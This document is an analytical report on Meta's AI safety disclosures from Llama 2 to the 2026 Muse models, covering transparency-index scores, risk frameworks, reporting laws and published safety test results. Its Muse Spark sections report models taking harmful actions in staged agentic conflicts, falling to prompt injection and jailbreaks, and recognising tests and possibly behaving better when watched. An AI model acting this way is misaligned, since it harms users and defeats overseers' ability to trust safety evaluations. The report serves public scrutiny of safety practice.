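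To earn the point for risk evaluation, a company had to give precise figures for most of the risks it had named. For Meta's three critical risks, that would mean at least two. The index includes a sample answer, only a few lines long, for an imaginary model. It names a public test, HarmBench, and gives the average share of attacks that succeeded for each risk: 0.02 for misinformation, 0.01 for harassment, 0.10 for cybersecurity, 0.12 for designing biological weapons and 0.02 for revealing personal information. A second sample answer, on the effect of safety measures, gives these rates before and after safety training, with cybersecurity falling from 0.56 to 0.10 and biological weapons from 0.62 to 0.12.

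This standard is not demanding, and in one respect Meta's tests suited the question better than HarmBench. HarmBench measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, while Meta's challenges addressed whether its help would be useful to an attacker. Meta therefore failed for not publishing a number, even though its test may have been more relevant than a shallow one that could pass. But outsiders can judge a test only if its results are published. To match the sample answer, Meta would have had to publish the number of challenges, the share that Llama 4 and each rival solved, and the level at which it would have worried.

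The pledge allows companies to withhold safety evaluations that would be irresponsible to publish. That exception seems unlikely to cover an overall success rate, from which an attacker could learn almost nothing about method. Meta did not invoke it. Google, by contrast, gave specific reasons for some of its refusals, such as the danger of revealing trade secrets, though these mostly concerned training data and computing power.

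### The Frontier AI Framework

In response to the index's request for the results of its risk evaluations, Meta cited its Frontier AI Framework instead of the cyber passage. The framework is a February 2025 policy on how Meta weighs risk when deciding whether to release a model. In the excerpt Meta submitted, staff assess the "residual risk", the danger that remains after testing and safeguards. Research and product teams review the assessment, with reviewers from other fields if necessary. A leadership team then approves the model, asks for more testing or information, or requires further safeguards.

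All of these steps are internal, and the excerpt does not mention Meta publishing the results. Meta had been asked about its findings but described its procedure, so Stanford CRFM did not award the point. CRFM added that it was unclear whether the assessments covered the risks named in the model card or produced precise measurements.

The framework did earn Meta the point for risk thresholds, which required a company to explain which harmful outcomes it was concerned about, how in general it measured them, and what would make it delay, block or change a release. Meta published its thresholds in the framework and a verdict on cyber risk in the model card, but not the measurements needed to check the verdict against the thresholds.

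### Meta's scores from 2023 to 2025

In October 2023, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), ranked Meta's Llama 2 first of ten models in the index's original edition, with 54 points. Meta scored 60 in May 2024 and 31 in December 2025, a fall of 29 points that Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) confirms. Among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta went from first to last. Wan and colleagues also give its 2025 score as 28 in one place and the fall since 2024 as 23 points in another, but these are errors, since the individual marks add up to 31.

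Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes, as a caveat to the scores, that the questions changed a great deal between the last two editions. The team kept 9 unchanged, reworked 36 and wrote 55 new ones, often with stricter criteria. Meta lost some points on technicalities. It published its chips' running hours (7.38 million) and power (700 watts), which imply energy use of up to about 5,200 megawatt-hours, but it got no point for energy because it had given watts. The markers were lenient elsewhere, giving Meta a point for protections for business customers even though it had answered "Not disclosed".

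Stricter questions probably don't explain most of the fall, because Amazon, Anthropic and Google faced the same ones and lost only 2, 5 and 6 points. This comparison is rough, since those companies also changed what they disclosed and the new questions may have suited them better. More directly, Wan and colleagues found five things that Meta had disclosed in 2024 but not in 2025: the instructions it gave to people producing training data, the stages of training, the purpose of each stage, the number of chips, and the behaviour it permitted or prohibited in the model. The information about behaviour had come from the Llama 2 paper, and Meta published no paper for Llama 4.

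The index's 2024 edition still assessed Llama 2, and the next edition assessed Llama 4, so the index never scored Llama 3, for which Meta had published its most detailed safety results. The scores therefore cannot show whether Meta's reporting improved in between, but a comparison of the Llama 3 paper with the Llama 4 model card clearly shows a decline.

The index's final question asked each company for a complete list of its commitments to governments. Meta listed only its commitment from the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, which it linked to its Frontier AI Framework. Stanford CRFM did not award the point because the answer left out other promises, such as the White House commitments. The omission does not amount to a withdrawal, and whoever filled in the form may have forgotten the pledge. But Meta prepared its answers in May and June 2025, less than two years after making the pledge, and it did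 not add the White House commitments to the published version after the markers objected.

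## The Muse models and reporting required by law, 2026

Meta's next major model after Llama 4 was Muse Spark, built by a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta announced it on 8 April 2026 in *Introducing Muse Spark*. Unlike Llama, it was closed. People could use it through Meta AI, the company's chatbot, but could not download its weights. Meta published far more about Muse Spark's safety than it had about Llama's.

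| Release in 2026 | How Meta offered it | Safety document | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, 8 April | Meta AI | Safety & Preparedness Report | Dated 28 April, 20 days after launch |
| Muse Spark Contemplating, a deep-reasoning mode | Meta AI | Shorter report on the same plan | Dated 3 June |
| Muse Spark 1.1, 9 July | Meta AI and a service for developers | Evaluation Report | Dated launch day |
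| Muse Spark 1.3, 2 September | Service for developers and Muse Code, a coding product | Launch post links a report on benchmark methods | Highest reasoning setting delayed for more safety tests |
| Muse Wonder, 12 October | Service for developers and Muse Code | Model card | At launch, with a full report promised "soon" |
| Muse Spark Open, 15 October | Downloadable weights | Model card | At launch, with a full report promised "soon" |

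Meta also released a small open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August, according to the software company Mixpeek. The model has 30 billion parameters and its own model card, which a user copied to the *Optime 30B* page on Hugging Face.

The September version of the White House commitments would cover Muse Spark, which Meta expected to exceed its existing models. The July version is harder to apply to Muse Spark if the "current" frontier moves with time, because Meta described the model as competitive with its rivals, not better overall. The July version more plausibly covers Muse Wonder. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents it as a frontier model that leads on personal and professional agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps), and the headline of Forlini's *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (2026) also describes Meta as having caught up. But leading on some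 tasks does not make Muse Wonder "overall more powerful" than every other model.

### The 2026 framework

On the day it launched Muse Spark, Meta published a companion post, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), announcing its Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The framework replaced the 2025 Frontier AI Framework and added loss of control, meaning AI that people can no longer reliably oversee, to the risks Meta assesses. Meta also promised a new series of Safety & Preparedness Reports that would give its risk assessments, test results, reasons for releasing a model and "any limitations we're still working to address". The promise to give reasons for a release went beyond the 2023 pledge, which did not ask companies to explain their release decisions.

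Under the framework, Meta writes down threat scenarios, such as a small group of unskilled people succeeding at complex work with pathogens. A model is "high risk" if it could substantially contribute to any of these scenarios. Meta may still release it if the risk remaining after safeguards is "moderate or lower". For Muse Spark, the main decision-makers were Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk.

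The companion post refers to the Muse Spark report as if it were already available, but the report is dated 28 April. Unless an earlier version had been posted, users had only Meta's summary for the first 20 days. The summary described the safeguards as strong in every category Meta had measured, but gave no figures.

### The Muse Spark report and the seven items

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is more than 150 pages long and is the fullest safety document Meta published for any Muse model in 2026.

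| Reporting item | What the report contains | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on biology, chemistry, hacking and AI research, beside rivals' scores; no chapter on everyday abilities | Reported, mainly for dangerous capabilities |
| Limitations | Figures for invented facts, overconfidence, flattery and leaks of private information | Reported |
| Appropriate uses | Describes the model's use in Meta AI; no chapter on intended uses | Partly reported |
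| Inappropriate uses | Requests that Meta's content policy disallows | Reported |
| Safety evaluations | Detailed results on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control; none in figures on compliance with content policy | Mostly reported |
| Societal risks | Catastrophic risks in depth; no measure of bias between groups of people in the summary scorecards | Partly reported |
| Results of adversarial testing | Success rates for several kinds of attack | Reported |

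In the most serious finding, Meta judged Muse Spark without safeguards to be "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help an attacker. Muse Spark scored 49.7 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures practical help with laboratory problems, almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (49.5). Meta considered Muse Spark's results in biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting well above those of human experts.

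A chart in Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) gives Llama 4 Maverick's score on the same test as 26.1 per cent. Meta had left such results out of Maverick's model card in 2025. The score is reassuring about Llama 4, at least by comparison, and publishing it evidently did no harm, so the omission is harder to defend as responsible caution.

Meta also tested the model on the practical obstacles to an attack, such as acquiring, producing and delivering an agent. Muse Spark scored 50.0 on biological threats, 66.7 on chemical threats and 92.0 on carrying out an operation. An open-weight rival, identified only as "Model A", scored 56.3, 53.3 and 92.0. Meta had also withheld its rivals' names in the Llama 3 paper, for no obvious reason, but withholding this one makes sense because it would tell an attacker which model to download.

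After adding safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. Its main published evidence is the system's refusal rate for dangerous requests, which was 98.0 per cent on one biological test, compared with 75.4 per cent for GPT-5.4. Meta withheld details of its other safeguards, which include monitoring users over long periods, saying that disclosure would weaken them. This is a reasonable use of the pledge's exception for information that would be irresponsible to publish, because readers know something is missing and why. Meta also postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help a well-resourced group develop a new kind of biological weapon, although it believed the risks might be similar.

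The results on adversarial testing are much less flattering:

| Test (lower is better) | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attempts to get disallowed answers (StrongREJECT v2) | 44.6% | 37.6% | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| Prompt injection (AgentDojo) | 11.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| Harmful tasks carried out as an agent (AgentHarm) | 26.0% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 21.6% |
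| Harmful actions in staged conflicts (Agentic Misalignment) | 47.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 51.4% |

Meta pointed out that Muse Spark could not yet use people's outside tools in Meta AI, so most of the agent results were a baseline for future products. The company still published figures showing that its model did far worse than its competitors' models. It had published nothing comparable for Llama 4.

Some of the better results are less certain than they look, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any model it had examined before. In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark voiced such suspicions in 19.8 per cent of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0 per cent from internal ones. A follow-up found some effect on behaviour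 in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which tested dangerous capabilities. Meta acknowledged that tests of behaviour cannot rule out that a model is sophisticated enough to make its results look credible.

The companion post states that Muse Spark was "at the frontier in avoiding ideological bias" but gives no score or comparison. The safety report has a related section on how the model handles cultural differences and plural values, but this is different from measuring whether it treats groups of people equally. The Llama 2 paper included such measurements.

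### The later reports

The report on Muse Spark Contemplating covers only the tests that Meta thought longer reasoning might affect. On MASK, which measures whether a model lies under pressure, it scored 82.5 per cent for honesty, compared with 89.1 per cent for the standard model. Meta described the model as showing "robust epistemic integrity under adversarial pressure". Meta published both scores, so readers can see that this description is generous.

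Muse Spark 1.1 was a larger change. Meta opened it to outside developers, whose software could now give the model tools and instructions. *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* advertised major gains in using tools and computers. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) is dated the same day as the launch and adds the chapter on general capabilities that the April report lacked. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the share solved at the first attempt rose from 65.4 to 92.9 per cent. Meta could no longer rule out "high risk" for cyberattacks either, though it again judged the risk moderate or lower with safeguards in place.

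Meta also reported large improvements in safety. Harmful actions in the staged conflicts fell from 47.7 to 1.1 per cent, and successful prompt injections on AgentDojo fell from 11.9 to 0.7 per cent. On StrongREJECT v2 the attack success rate fell to 0.5 per cent, but the starting point is uncertain because the original Muse Spark's rate was 44.6 per cent in the April scorecard and 25.2 in the July one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate also dropped between the two, from 81.7 to 51.0. Both models were supposedly unchanged, so Meta probably altered the test, but the July scorecard does not explain how. The drop from 25.2 to 0.5 is still large, but comparing April's 44.6 with July's 0.5 would overstate the improvement.

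The July report compares 1.1 with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Fortune (2026) observed that Meta did not say how 1.1 compared with the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that 1.1 trailed them on one coding leaderboard. The pledge does not require comparisons with rivals, so the omission matters more for Meta's marketing than for its compliance.

In September, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) stated that the model's highest reasoning setting would follow once the company had finished "additional safety testing". Delaying a risky feature until the tests are done is sensible. That month Meta also published Sheasha's *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026), which explains the safeguards in its Muse agent to help users judge how far they can trust it. The pledge did not cover finished products such as this agent, but it had a similar purpose.

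For Muse Wonder, Meta went back to publishing a short document first. The model card covers intended uses, including writing, coding and research. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, it also acknowledges inaccurate or biased answers, mistakes in long chains of reasoning and weak spatial understanding. Meta recommends that a person confirm any irreversible action. Meta could not rule out "high risk" for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, but rated the risk remaining with them as moderate or lower. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* promised a full report with further safety evaluations "soon". The launch post called Muse Wonder the company's "most aligned model to date" before that report was published.

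### What outsiders can check

Anyone with access to a closed Muse model can ask it questions and run public tests on it. In April, they could test Muse Spark only through the chatbot, because Meta offered no service for developers until July. Some of Meta's own tests came from outside the company. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* reports that Meta used PropensityBench, which researchers at the university built with the company Scale AI. Others can run public tests like this one on rival models, and on Muse Spark where its interface allows.

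Outsiders must take other results on trust. Meta measured dangerous capabilities partly on a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark that had no safety training and that the public cannot use. Some benchmarks are private, and outsiders cannot inspect the monitoring that supports Meta's judgement of the remaining risk. Meta also warned that it updates Meta AI often, so the results describe the system only around the time of launch. An outsider who got a different result months later could not tell whether Meta's figure had been wrong or the system had changed.

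Muse Spark Open removes several of these obstacles. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Researchers can keep a fixed copy, repeat Meta's tests, study the model's internal workings and train it further. Downloading the model requires approval on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and running it at home takes two high-end Mac computers, though several hosting companies also offer it. Even with the weights, outsiders cannot check what Meta filtered out of the training data or how its staff weighed the threat scenarios.

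The April safety report is also a poor guide to the risks of Muse Spark Open, because users can retrain the open model. Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning, in which someone trains away a model's refusals, for that report because users had no access to the weights. Users of Muse Spark Open have the weights and can run the model without Meta's monitoring or filters. The risk from a determined attacker is therefore closer to Meta's rating of the model without safeguards, which was "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons for both Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had planned to release the weights of version 1.2, so Muse Spark Open is probably based on a model at least as capable as those two.

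Meta stated that the open model had additional safety training and "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". By then it had renamed the framework the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The launch post does not explain how a model in this family could meet those thresholds once users could remove its safeguards. One possible answer is that filtering dangerous material from the training data is harder to reverse than training a model to refuse. Another is that an attacker gains less from Muse Spark Open if another open model is just as useful, as the scores for Model A suggest. But an outsider needs test results to judge either argument, particularly from a version with the refusals trained away.

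Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon". In April it had promised additional reports for any version with a different risk profile, but set no date. The delay matters more for this release than for Muse Wonder because Meta can restrict or withdraw a closed model if a late report reveals a serious problem, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

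### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Meta ranked sixth of eight companies, with an overall grade in the D range, according to Kulp's *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind led with a C+ or C. A panel of academics and governance experts graded the companies on subjects such as safety frameworks, risk assessment and current harms, using public documents and the companies' survey answers.

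Meta was the only American company that did not answer the survey, so the panel judged it on public material alone. A low grade could therefore reflect weak safety practices, weak disclosure or both. Kulp quotes no response from Meta. The grades predate every Muse model, and the April report would have given the panel much more evidence on risk assessment than the Llama 4 card did.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed the low grades across the industry on a lack of regulation. By the time Meta released Muse Spark, however, laws in both California and Europe required it to report on its models.

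### Whether the pledge still applies

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to give the federal government the results of their red-teaming. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The revocation did not cancel the White House commitments, which the companies had made three months before the order and independently of it. By their terms, the commitments last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force, so whether they still apply depends on how closely the new laws match them.

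California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Kulp describes it as the first law to require frontier developers to disclose safety information about catastrophic risks. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest rules apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new or substantially modified model. They may leave out trade secrets and information that would endanger the public, but must generally describe what kind of material they removed and why. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

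The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of new general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the documentation it requires goes to regulators or to companies that build on the models.

| Reporting item | SB 53: public report | EU AI Act: documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Only as part of catastrophic-risk assessments | Yes, for companies building on the model |
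| Limitations | Not required | Yes, for companies building on the model |
| Appropriate uses | Yes | Yes |
| Inappropriate uses | Yes, as restrictions on use | Yes, as an acceptable use policy |
| Safety evaluations | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Yes, for regulators, if the model poses systemic risk |
| Societal risks | Catastrophic risks only | Developers must assess systemic risks, but need not publish a general report |
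| Results of adversarial testing | Only if part of catastrophic-risk assessments | Testing required for systemic-risk models, with documentation for regulators |

SB 53 is stricter than the pledge about timing. If Muse Spark was above the computing threshold, a report dated 20 days after launch would have missed the law's deadline, although Meta could have met it with an earlier, shorter document.

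In Europe, developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta was still bound by the law, but had to demonstrate compliance in some other way. Releasing weights does not remove the main duties either. As Constantin explains, the Act's exemption for open-source models does not apply to those classed as posing systemic risk. Muse Spark Open is likely to be one of these, given its size and abilities.

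The better reading is that Meta's reporting pledge still stands, though still without enforcement, because neither SB 53 nor the EU Act gives the public what Meta promised. There is a case that these laws have replaced the pledge, since SB 53 requires a public report with each major release, covers the dangers that most worried the White House and carries penalties. But SB 53 is one state's law, and it does not require developers to report ordinary limitations, unfairness or bias. The EU Act covers more of the seven items, but the one summary it requires every developer to publish is about training data, which the pledge did not mention. If Meta decided that the laws had replaced the pledge, it could comply with SB 53 without publishing Muse Spark's rate of invented facts or any measure of bias.
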